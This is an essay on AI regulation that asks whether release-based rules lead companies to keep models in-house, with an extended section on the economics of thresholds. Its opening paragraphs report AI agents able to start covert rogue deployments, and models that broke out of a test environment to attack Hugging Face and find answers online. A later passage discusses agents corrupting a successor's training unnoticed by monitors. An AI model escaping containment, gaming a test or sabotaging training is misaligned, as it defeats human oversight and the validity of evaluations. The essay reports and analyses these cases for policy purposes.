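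Events in 2026 made METR's case much stronger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study found that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that the break-ins that followed in the summer involved Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. According to MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills and broke out of their closed environment to look for the answers online.

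MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law should cover the development process. They quote Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, whose October 2026 article called for safeguards on use "behind closed doors" as well as on releases. All three make the coverage claim. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI was evaluating the models, so even a reformed law might have applied too late if its duties began only when staff started using a model for real work.

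An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Companies' practice may fall short of that standard. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

### Rushed reports and false reassurance

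A narrower complaint is that release triggers lead to poor work. AI companies are often in a great hurry to launch, and a launch is already complicated. If a company can't release a model until it has finished a risk report, everyone involved will press for the report to be ready by launch day, whatever its quality. Safety researchers then have to drop other work to meet a deadline set by the sales plan.

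If all the required work comes just before release, staff and officials may also start to treat unreleased models as safe. Even those who know better may concentrate on the work that has a deadline. And if reports are due only at release, outsiders get none on a model that the company keeps for itself, although they most need information when internal models are far ahead of those on sale.

Moving the deadline to the start of internal use wouldn't end the rush, because staff would be waiting for the new model and the company would have even less time to prepare. Reporting on a regular schedule, such as every quarter, would relieve the pressure on any single launch.

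This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules keep models in-house. The complaint assumes companies are so eager to release models that they cut corners, and a company that eager is unlikely to forgo a launch to avoid writing a report. Both could still be true at different times, if companies rush to release while they need customers' money and hold back once they need it less.

Some critics suggest that requiring assessments before release could discourage companies from releasing models at all, and so make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The mechanism is plausible, but the critics are conjecturing about how companies would respond, not reporting what any company has done.

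### Which steps need companies to respond to incentives

Much of the AI Futures argument requires only that the rules themselves delay release. If staff can keep using a model during the delay, the gap between internal and public models widens. Whether the gap then keeps growing is a separate question.

In June 2026, the White House began approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Andrew Curran argued that the approvals slowed releases but not training, so the gap between companies' internal models and public ones would "steadily widen". Mowshowitz (2026), in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, agreed that development would continue at the same speed, but expected the public to stay a fixed amount behind. He also thought the first few weeks of review would add little delay, because companies need that time for other launch work anyway.

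Mowshowitz is right about the arithmetic. Suppose a company finishes a better model every two months and normally starts selling each one two months later. A one-month review would put the public three months behind, and the gap would stay at three months unless reviews got longer or the company changed its behaviour. But if AI research is speeding up, the gap in capability can grow even when the gap in months doesn't, so Curran's prediction could still come true in the sense that matters most to the AI Futures author.

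Mechanical delay explains some of the listed measures' effects much better than others. The federal approvals clearly can hold up a release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes them as a "de facto" licensing system, whose framework the administration has not published. SB 53 adds so little to a launch that critics who blame it for a wide gap have to show that companies are avoiding it. They need the same evidence to claim that any rule leads a company to hold a model longer than the procedure takes, or never to release it.

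Patel suggests that companies might do so because releasing a model takes a lot of work that contributes nothing to AI research. The company has to build classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. Sales also matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic's own use makes up roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. More than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

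These figures suggest that Anthropic needs customers less for its research than it used to, but they are one investor's estimates and do not show that it has held anything back to avoid a rule. Hardly any of the costs on Patel's list come from a statute. He expects the gap to widen by default, and if he is right, repealing SB 53 would make little difference.

One of Patel's reasons does involve government. He suggests that if each new model threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that releasing it will provoke a crackdown, while doing the same research in private would attract less attention. That would be an incentive to keep models in-house, but it comes from the visibility of a release rather than any written trigger, so removing the duties that apply at release would not eliminate it.

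### Misuse and the time that delay buys

Holding back a dangerous model can protect people. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners so that defenders could prepare for its hacking abilities before less responsible actors had a similar model, according to *The Deferral Trap*. If the partners find and fix flaws in widely used software over three months, attackers who later get such a model will have fewer flaws to exploit. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated going further and reserving future frontier models for internal use.

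The AI Futures author expects this benefit to be short-lived, and considers the effect of delay on misuse unclear over roughly one to five years and likely harmful beyond that. Public use helps people learn a model's risks and lets many more defenders work with it. The head start is also temporary. In June 2026, Mowshowitz expected open models, which anyone can download, to match Mythos within about a year.

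The author also worries that if companies withhold several generations of models and then release the newest, society will have to adjust all at once to changes it could have met gradually. A fixed delay mostly avoids this, because if every model reaches the public three months late, people still see the same series of improvements. The worry is therefore a strong argument against withholding models indefinitely but a much weaker one against a review of fixed length. The author grants that permanently keeping public models well behind internal ones might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, though it would be expensive and hard to sustain.

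Early access for chosen defenders makes more sense for a model whose main danger is hacking than for one whose main danger is biological misuse. The author thinks attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. Refusals work less well against hacking, because someone repairing a system often needs the same information as someone attacking it.

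Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public isn't safe enough for AI research either. He reasons that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone build a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch agents corrupting the training of the next model. Brinton takes the same view and would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research.

Patel's argument is convincing about monitoring but less so about misuse by customers. A model that a determined stranger can trick into giving dangerous advice may pose little risk among a small group of vetted researchers. A period on the market without incidents also wouldn't prove that a model is safe for research, because ordinary customers would give it few opportunities to tamper with a successor's training. AdamYedidia, who otherwise largely agrees with Patel, is also unconvinced that such a period would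 prove this.

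## The case that other forces decide when models are released

AI companies held back finished models before any of these laws existed. OpenAI completed the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. People who doubt that release triggers matter can argue that the same causes, such as testing or a shortage of chips, still delay releases now. They can add that AI companies make their money by selling good models, so a duty to publish a report is far too small a burden to stop them from releasing one.

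### What a company loses by waiting

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.38 billion in the same months of 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A transparency report largely reuses a system card, so $1 million seems a high estimate of what it would cost to prepare. That would be less than 0.02% of one month's revenue, which averaged about $5.7 billion. Losing even a small share of customers would cost far more.

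Customers can also leave quickly. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that about 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage. Many of them can send their next task to a rival. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the fall largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', though he mentions claims that demand also dips at that time of year. If he is right, a company that holds back its best model can see its growth slow within a quarter.

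Investors add to the pressure. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, at least five times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Employees paid partly in shares also want revenue to grow.

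Releasing a model can also hurt competitors. In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the board that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email, which Willison (2026) quotes, became public through a lawsuit. It is better evidence than a press statement because Altman was writing to the board.

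But GPT-3 was by then more than two years old, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release something better than its rivals could offer, and a model far weaker than its best was enough. If every leading company holds back its newest model, each can compete with its second best.

Competitors can copy restrictions too. Anthropic announced limited access to Mythos on 7 April 2026, and a week later OpenAI offered its own hacking model, a version of GPT-5.4, to vetted users only. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out that how long such restraint lasts depends on who else can build the same thing. It cites a 3.3% lead for the best closed model over the best open one on a popular leaderboard. A company whose rivals are that close can't withhold a model for long without losing the benefit of having built it first.

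### How much the law adds to what companies already do

Anthropic (2025) argued in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. Anthropic had said earlier, in comments on a draft report from the governor's AI working group, that it published the results of its safety tests with each major release.

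Companies chose to publish system cards at release before California's SB 53 required disclosure then. Repealing the law wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive critics describe, because customers and journalists would still expect a system card at launch.

Anthropic supported the bill, so it had a reason to present the burden as light. But its endorsement also contains an argument for the other side. It warned that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. When the act was about to take effect, Anthropic added that companies could no longer abandon these practices "quietly" as models became more capable. If that is why the law is needed, the report is a light burden only while companies are willing to publish it anyway. Once a company would rather keep its test results secret, the burden becomes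 significant, and keeping the model in-house is one way to avoid it.

### Reasons to wait that no law creates

**Safety testing** can easily account for several months between a model's first internal use and its release. Staff can start using the model while testers are still working on the protections needed for customers. In the earlier example, the company might finish those protections in late May and start selling in June, without trying to avoid a rule. However, some of this testing is hard to classify as voluntary or required, because SB 53 can legally oblige a large developer to run a test it once promised voluntarily.

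**Scarce computing capacity** also holds models back. *Release tension* (2026), in *The Economist*, notes that Anthropic priced Mythos at five times the price of its best public model, which suggests Mythos needs much more computing power. The company had already limited how much customers could use Claude at certain times of day. Restricting Mythos let the company add customers as chips became available, while its own researchers used the model from the start.

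The shortage is partly a choice, though, because Anthropic decides how much computing capacity to keep for itself before it tells customers that capacity is short. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, close to what the leaked Situational Awareness letter estimated. The company could have served more people by doing less research.

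**Copying** gives companies another reason to delay release. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and uses them to train a weaker one. In February 2026, Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation by three Chinese laboratories. Contracts and lawsuits may deter some copiers, but a rival can't collect any answers until it has access to the model. If a rival needs three months of access to copy a particular skill, moving the model's release from February to June delays the copy from May to September.

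A company may also want **exclusive use** of a model. Delaney and Acharya give the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and reserved for its engineers. Selling such a tool would help competitors and might expose company secrets. A company can try to sell a model widely while barring its rivals, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to its API, but that is harder to enforce than keeping the model inside the company.

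Keeping a model exclusive can help a company's products as well as its research. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that if one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup, but a company with a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that rivals can't match. The article accepts that this would probably "demolish" revenue from API sales. It also quotes Altman rejecting the idea ("I want to put that in everyone's hands"), though an executive about to sell shares and subscriptions would be expected to say that.

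Exclusivity of this kind does not always widen the gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic offered a new model only through its own coding app, other software firms would lose access, but the public could still use the model and a release trigger would still apply. The trigger would not apply if Anthropic used the model only to write the app's code, because the public would never use the model itself.

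Finally, a developer may hold a model back because it is **dangerous**, the reason Anthropic gave for limiting access to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a preview version completed more than 70% of expert-level hacking tasks, so the concern is credible. SB 53 is a poor alternative explanation for the limited release. Letting partners use Mythos on their own systems in April probably counted as deployment, so Anthropic would have owed a transparency report then. Withholding the model from everyone else afterwards would have spared it few or no obligations under the act.

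Any of these reasons could explain the gap in the example, where staff use the model from February and customers from June, but what ends the wait should differ in each case. A gap caused by scarce chips should shrink when new data centres open. If a company fears copying, it has little reason to keep waiting once rivals have an equally good model. A gap caused by danger should last until the company has working safeguards or defenders have had time to prepare, and should be longest for models with the most dangerous skills. If a company is waiting because it wants to avoid publishing a report, none of these changes should shorten the gap much.

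### When a model is worth more in the laboratory

The best reply is that this is mostly right but going out of date. As AI does more of the research, a company gains more from using its best model to build the next one. The incentive to release that model weakens, and a regulatory burden that was once trivial could change the decision.

Anthropic's plans are a real example of this. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share-sale filing, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites figures that Anthropic's research institute published in June 2026: Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer produces about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In November, the company told investors that it "may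 imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its voluntary safety policy.

These figures suggest the change is close, but they measure different things. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much scientific progress, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. Companies also write the risk sections of such filings to cover anything that might happen, but a company that only wanted to impress customers would have little reason to put this warning there.

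A bigger difficulty for the reply is that a company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time. The model's value to researchers is a reason to withhold it only if selling it gets in the way of the research, by taking chips and staff time or by helping rivals catch up. As long as money can buy more chips, sales also help fund the research that supposedly makes customers unnecessary. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing capacity under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts.

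Anthropic could nonetheless survive for a while without revenue. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. At that rate, it could have paid its bills for about two years with no sales. Its costs are rising fast, however, and investors who had bought into a growing business would object if it gave up its revenue. Still, with these reserves, the company could afford to delay one model for several months while it went on selling older ones.

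*How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* extends the argument beyond research. If a customer uses a model to make money, the developer might earn more by entering that business itself and keeping all the gains. The piece cites rumours that the laboratory SSI trades on financial markets, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. The rumours are weak evidence, and a company can buy a drug business and still sell its model to other drug companies.

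Based on these figures, Anthropic still appears to have far more to gain from releasing models than it could lose from a transparency report. It could probably also withstand long delays, and it already devotes more computing to research than to customers. It seems closer to preferring to keep a model unreleased than its sales alone would suggest, but nobody outside the company can say when it would reach that point.

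A small rule would matter most around that point. Suppose releasing a model now instead of in six months would bring $2 billion in profit but cost the company $500 million by slowing its research and helping rivals. A rule that adds $20 million in costs would not change the decision. If that $500 million cost rises to $1.99 billion, the same rule makes waiting the better choice. If it rises to $3 billion, the company waits with or without the rule. So the reply implies that release triggers could do real damage for a period, but also that removing them would eventually stop helping.

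### The facts in dispute

The two positions disagree on these questions:

- **How much revenue does a company lose by holding back its best model while still selling the previous one?** Total revenue exaggerates the loss, because many customers would stay. The smaller the loss, the more a rule could matter.
- **How much does selling a model slow the company's own research?** The answer depends on whether it can buy more chips and how quickly rivals can learn from the model.
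- **What does crossing a release trigger cost beyond what the company would do voluntarily?** The answer depends mostly on what rivals, critics or courts would do with a published report, which is hard to estimate.
- **Do companies wait longer than testing, computing shortages and official reviews require?** If they do, avoidance becomes a more plausible explanation, though fear of copying and a wish for exclusive use would also have to be ruled out.
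- **Did gaps change when rules took effect?** A widening at companies that a rule covers, without a similar widening at comparable companies outside it, would support the critics. A widening everywhere would point to other causes.
- **Do rivals' releases still force a company's hand?** If companies keep their best models inside even after competitors release equally good ones, the commercial pull is weaker than its defenders believe.
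- **Do the people who choose release dates discuss legal duties when they do so?** Emails and board papers could answer this more directly than any comparison of dates, but outsiders seldom see them without a lawsuit.

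## When a rule changes a release decision: the economics of thresholds

Economists have a well-developed theory of how people and firms respond to thresholds, mostly from research on taxes. The response depends on how sharply costs rise at the threshold. For a release rule, it also depends on whether delaying release removes the cost or only postpones it.

### Kinks and notches

At a **kink**, the cost of each further unit rises but the total does not jump. Suppose people pay 20% tax on income up to $50,000 and 30% on anything above that. Someone whose income rises from $50,000 to $50,001 pays 30 cents in tax on the extra dollar instead of 20. They have slightly less reason to earn that dollar, but it still adds 70 cents to their take-home pay.

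At a **notch**, the total jumps. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, while a couple with $30,001 got back 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost $600.

Rules for firms can have the same shape. Suppose a reporting rule costs $2 million a year for any firm with more than $500 million in revenue, and each further dollar of sales brings 20 cents of profit. A firm that grows from $500 million to $501 million earns another $200,000 but pays $2 million. It is worse off until its revenue reaches $510 million, so a firm that expects to reach only $506 million would make more profit by stopping at $500 million. A 1% levy on revenue above $500 million would be a kink instead. The firm with $501 million would pay $10,000, and growth would increase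 profit at every size.

These examples depend on an amount. Slemrod separates them from "characteristic" notches, where legal treatment depends on what kind of thing something is. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and manufacturers responded with a three-wheeled motorcycle that had benches for up to eight passengers. A release trigger is also a characteristic notch. The first outside customer can bring the whole duty into force, and a second adds no further duty. An AI company might respond similarly by describing a partner programme as evaluation, which California's definition of deployment can exclude.

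### The person or firm at the margin

Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, worked out how many people should gather at a kink. Let z be the income at which the tax rate rises, t the rate below that point and Δt the size of the rise. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income changes when the share they keep of each further dollar changes by 1%. Now take the highest earner who would cut their income to exactly z because of the kink. Without it, that person would have earned Δz more, where

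Δz / z = e × Δt / (1 − t)

In the example, z is $50,000, t is 0.2 and Δt is 0.1. If e is 0.25, Δz is about $1,560. Everyone who would have earned between $50,000 and $51,560 now earns $50,000. If each $1,000 band of income would normally contain 200 people, about 310 gather at the kink. This clustering is called **bunching**. A researcher who doesn't know e can find it by dividing the number of extra people by the normal number per band, which gives Δz in thousands of dollars, and then solving for e.

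The formula is an approximation for small tax rises. For larger ones, Saez gives

(z + Δz) / z = [(1 − t₁) / (1 − t₂)]^e

where t₁ and t₂ are the rates below and above the kink. In the example, this gives a Δz of about $1,700.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) analyzes a notch by identifying the taxpayer who is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and making the best available choice above it. In the reporting example, this is the firm that would reach $510 million. Firms that would land between $500 million and $510 million cut back to $500 million, and larger firms keep growing, so there should be no firms in between.

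A kink leaves no such hole, and it produces no bunching if people don't respond to tax rates at all (e is zero). A notch still produces some bunching in that case, because a firm with $505 million in revenue could make more profit by selling less.

The marginal firm can be well above the threshold even when the rule is cheap. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, model a labour rule of the kind that applies to French firms with 50 or more employees. The marginal firm is the one for which

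profit with 49 employees = best profit with more employees − cost of the rule

In their numerical example, the rule adds 1% to the wage bill and a fixed cost equal to 7% of one worker's pay. For a firm with 60 employees, that comes to only about two-thirds of one worker's pay. Yet the marginal firm is indifferent between 60 employees and 49, because the last few employees bring in barely more than they cost.

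### From a count of firms to the cost of a rule

Researchers can estimate what a rule costs firms from bunching, which shows how much revenue firms will give up to avoid the rule. Suppose a rule applies from $500 million in revenue, and without it there would be one firm in each $1 million band around that level. Instead, there are ten extra firms just below the threshold and none between $500 million and $510 million. The marginal firm, which would have had revenue of about $510 million, therefore gave up $10 million. At 20 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, the rule must cost that firm about $2 million.

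Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, applied this reasoning to an American auditing rule for companies whose shares held by outsiders are worth at least $75 million. Between $66 million and $75 million, a smooth curve predicted 1,334 firm-years (one firm in one year), or about 148 per $1 million. The actual count was 257 higher. Dividing 257 by 148 gives roughly $1.7 million, the average amount by which firms near the threshold had reduced the value of those shares.

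Estimating the rule's cost takes another step, because a firm with $1.7 million less in outside shares does not necessarily lose $1.7 million. With further assumptions, Dharmapala estimates a net cost of $4 million to $6 million per firm. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, make the conversion using an estimate of what a company loses when it relies more on debt and less on shares than it would like.

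All these calculations require an estimate of how many firms would be near the threshold without the rule. Researchers usually get it by fitting a smooth curve to firms further away and extending the curve to the threshold. The result will be wrong if something else, such as a round number or another law, also makes firms cluster at that size. Ewens and colleagues checked for this and found no excess of firms in years when the rules were not in force, or at sizes where no rule applied.

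The assumed curve matters most at a kink. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, prove that a kink alone cannot determine the elasticity, because for any elasticity some unseen distribution of people would produce the same data. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, reach a similar conclusion when they place no restrictions on people's preferences. For married, self-employed Americans, the usual method gives an elasticity of 0.77, while one of Bertanha and colleagues' alternatives gives 0.55 and another establishes only that it is at least 0.48. In their model, a notch can give a single answer because the hole above it provides additional evidence.

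Saez's method also assumes that everyone responds equally strongly to tax rates, and that having more money does not in itself change how much people work. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues tested these assumptions on self-employed Norwegians and rejected them (*Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, 2026).

People must also notice a threshold and be able to adjust. Kleven and Waseem estimate how many fail to do so by counting those who remain in the range that should be empty. Among the Pakistani wage earners they studied, about 90% of those in that range did not respond. If only one person in ten can respond, the observed bunching is a tenth of what it would be if everyone could.

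The method measures a rule's net cost to the firm. If an audit costs $3 million but saves the firm $1 million by increasing investors' trust, the firm will behave as if the rule cost $2 million.

### Paperwork and waiting periods

The same reasoning applies to a release. The following example uses invented round numbers. A company has a finished model that would add $300 million a month to its profit, compared with selling only its older models. Releasing it triggers a one-off duty that costs $10 million, whenever the release happens. The interest rate is 10% a year.

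If the company waits a month, it earns about $83,000 in interest by keeping the $10 million for longer, but it loses $300 million in profit. The new model would earn $83,000 in about 12 minutes, so the duty gives the company almost no reason to wait. For the interest alone to justify a month's delay, the duty would have to cost $36 billion.

The result is so lopsided because a company that postpones a release still owes the report later. By contrast, a firm that stays below 50 employees avoids the French rules for as long as it stays small. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to wait six months, the $20 million rule could therefore change the decision only if waiting removed the cost. If waiting only delayed the cost, the company would save just $1 million in interest.

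The company can save the full $10 million only by never releasing the model. Withholding it makes sense if the model would earn less than that over its lifetime, so a paperwork requirement is more likely to keep a niche model from being released than a flagship.

A fixed date can have a much larger effect. Slemrod has argued that taxpayers change timing more readily than anything else, and Best and Kleven (2018), in *Housing market responses to transaction taxes*, found that British property taxes distorted the timing of property sales. If a law will impose a costly requirement from 1 January, a company can avoid it for a nearly finished model by releasing the model in December. That would narrow the gap between internal and public models, at least briefly, though the company might also do less careful work to finish in time.

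Waiting periods can cost far more than paperwork. If the company has to submit its finished model for a 60-day review and can't use the time for other launch preparation, it loses two months of profit, or $600 million. The loss falls to $150 million if 45 of the 60 days overlap with work it had to do anyway, and to zero if the whole review does.

However, even the $600 million review gives the company no reason to hold the model for longer than 60 days. Submitting the model later wouldn't shorten the review, so the company does best to submit as early as officials allow. A long review can therefore delay release by its own length while causing little strategic avoidance. A report that costs $10 million to write causes little delay or avoidance.

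The $600 million figure assumes that the company never recovers the sales it misses during the delay. That is realistic if a better model will end this one's sales on a fixed date. If the model would sell for 12 months regardless of its release date, the company would receive the same $3.6 billion two months late, which would cost it about $60 million in interest. A review that delays every leading company equally might cost each closer to $60 million, because their rivals' models would also arrive late. A company that faces the review alone could also lose customers.

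### How often a company releases

Companies release models repeatedly, so a rule can also change how often they release them. Suppose a company improves its internal model steadily, and each release brings the public version level with it. One month after a release, the company is losing *a* dollars a month by not selling its newest version. After two months it is losing twice as much, and so on. Each release costs C, including testing, launch work and legal duties.

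If the company releases every T months, its losses from ageing over one interval add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of the release and dividing by T gives the average cost per month:

C/T + aT/2

Less frequent releases reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when

T = √(2C/a)

Suppose *a* is $100 million. If a release costs $5 million, the best interval is about ten days. If it costs $200 million, the best interval is two months.

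Because of the square root, the cost of a release has to quadruple before the interval doubles. Another $10 million of paperwork would lengthen the two-month interval by about a day and a half, but for the company that can release for $5 million, it would lengthen the interval from about ten days to 17. That company would probably bundle small updates together to file fewer reports. Customers would then wait another week for minor improvements, which is a real drawback but much less serious than a company hiding its best model.

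The cost per release may also fall over time, because a company that has written one report can reuse much of the work. Ewens and colleagues suggest that up-front costs help explain why regulation discourages companies from listing on the stock market more than it pushes listed companies to leave, since listed companies have already paid those costs. By the same logic, a release rule would burden a company's first release the most.

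In this model, a review period instead delays every release equally without changing how often releases occur, as in the earlier example of a one-month review. That holds only if the company can submit each AI model while officials are still reviewing the previous one. If officials can review only one of the company's models at a time, a two-month review also limits the company to one release every two months.

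Faster progress makes frequent releases more worthwhile, but the public version still falls further behind. If progress triples from one point a month to three on some capability index, and *a* triples with it, the best interval between releases falls from two months to about 1.2. Just before each release, the public version would be about 3.5 points behind, up from two.

### When waiting has its own rewards

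The company in these examples gains nothing from keeping a model to itself. Suppose instead that a release would destroy part of its research advantage by helping rivals and taking computing power away from its own staff. Avoiding that loss is worth $400 million in the first month and $50 million less each month after that, as rivals catch up.

Without any rule, the company should now wait two months, until exclusive use is worth no more than the $300 million a month it could earn from sales. Having to file a report costing $10 million would justify waiting only about an hour longer, because delaying that expense still saves only $83,000 a month in interest.

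What the report reveals can matter far more than the cost of writing it. Suppose it describes a research method, and the company would lose $900 million if rivals read it today. If the loss would be the same whenever they read it, waiting a month would save only about $7.5 million in interest. But if rivals are gradually discovering the method themselves, the loss shrinks as the company waits. If it shrinks by $150 million a month, the best wait before release grows from two months to five.

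| Illustrative case | Best time to release |
|---|---|
| No value in exclusive use, with or without a $10 million report | Immediately |
| Valuable exclusive use, no rule | After two months |
| Valuable exclusive use and a $10 million report | After two months and about an hour |
| Valuable exclusive use and a report whose harm falls by $150 million a month | After five months |
| Valuable exclusive use, no rule, and a weaker public version that earns $250 million of the $300 million | After seven months |

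The five-month case is the strongest argument against release triggers because the disclosure rule keeps the model internal for three more months. But the rule causes that delay only if rivals would learn the method sooner from the report than from using the model. Otherwise, the company would wait five months even without a reporting duty. California's SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, so a report that gave away a valuable method would be unusual. Embarrassing test results may be harder to leave out, but delaying release wouldn't necessarily make them less embarrassing.

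In the seven-month case, the company sells a weaker version and so loses only $50 million a month by keeping the best one. An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to do something similar, keeping a large model in-house because it was uneconomical to sell and rivals might copy it, and using it to train cheaper models for customers. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected them to release such models publicly. These are predictions by a small group, and participants also mentioned commercial pressure to release. If the half who expected secrecy are right, the economic model suggests that sales of weaker versions could make long delays affordable even without regulation.

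### Why bunching cannot settle the question for AI

A bunching estimate can't test this model of release because the method requires a quantity, such as income or number of employees, that would be smoothly distributed without the rule. A company has either released an AI model to outsiders or it hasn't, so there is no group of AI models just below the threshold for researchers to count.

A reporting duty has no threshold in the number of days between a model's first internal use and its release, so the report costs about the same after 20 days as after 200. A compulsory 30-day review might produce many releases on day 31, but they would reflect the length of the review rather than how much companies would pay to avoid it. The date of first internal use is also hard to establish, and models that companies never release would probably be missing from the data.

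Companies could in principle bunch below the training compute and revenue thresholds, since both are quantities. But the leading companies' revenues are already far above $500 million, and very few models come close to any given compute threshold. Dharmapala had about 161,000 observations, and Ewens and colleagues used a special version of the bunching method because they considered a few thousand listed firms a small sample. By contrast, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each may face different costs.

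With so few models, chance can easily look like avoidance. Suppose a researcher expects two models just below 10^26 operations and finds four. If companies chose independently, there would be four or more about one time in seven. In Dharmapala's data, the expected count was 1,334 and the actual count was 257 higher, while a similar calculation shows that chance would typically shift the count by about 37.

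## How firms respond to tax and firm-size thresholds

Tax and labour rules affect thousands of people and firms near each threshold, so researchers can see whether those people and firms avoid it and sometimes how. Responses tend to be large where people report the relevant number themselves and nobody checks it, and smaller where avoiding the threshold means earning less or employing fewer staff.

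### Income and turnover

The American earned income tax credit adds to the pay of low-income workers. It rises with earnings until it reaches a maximum, which creates a kink. In the 2010 published version of his study, Saez found that self-employed people clearly clustered at that kink, but employees did not. Employers report their employees' pay to the tax authority, while self-employed people largely report their own. A self-employed plumber can report the income that benefits him most by leaving out a job, but an employee would have to persuade her employer to change her hours. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern. He also found a cluster at the income where people start to owe income tax, but none at the other kinks.

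Kleven and Waseem studied notches in Pakistan's income tax, where crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on all of a person's income. They found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the notches, even though most of the wage earners in the range just above did not respond. They concluded that people's underlying sensitivity to tax rates was modest and that the large response came from the size of the jump in tax. A badly designed rule can therefore produce a large cluster even if the people it covers are not especially keen to avoid it.

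Firms also respond to closer scrutiny. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that Spanish firms cluster just below €6 million in reported revenue, above which a special tax unit monitors them. Garicano and colleagues cite this work as evidence of cheating in tax returns. This threshold is closer to an AI disclosure rule than most tax thresholds are, because crossing it mainly changes how much outsiders can find out about the firm.

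### A Finnish threshold that held back growth

From 1973 to 2009, Finland charged many firms a higher payroll tax rate once their capital depreciation, the yearly loss in value of things like buildings and machines, exceeded €50,500. The increase was about 2.5 percentage points for the firms with the most capital relative to their wage bill. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, followed firms from 1996 to 2016, before and after the government abolished the threshold. They estimate that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by about 18% while it applied. The shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold.

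Firms that large had no reason to shrink below €50,500. There were fewer of them because fewer small firms had ever crossed the threshold. Suppose 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small. In the long run, half of all firms will be large. If a threshold deters 30% of the small firms that would have crossed, only 7% cross each year, and the share of large firms settles at about 41%. That is also roughly 18% fewer large firms. Most of the missing ones may be far from the threshold, so counting only the firms clustered just below it could miss most of the effect.

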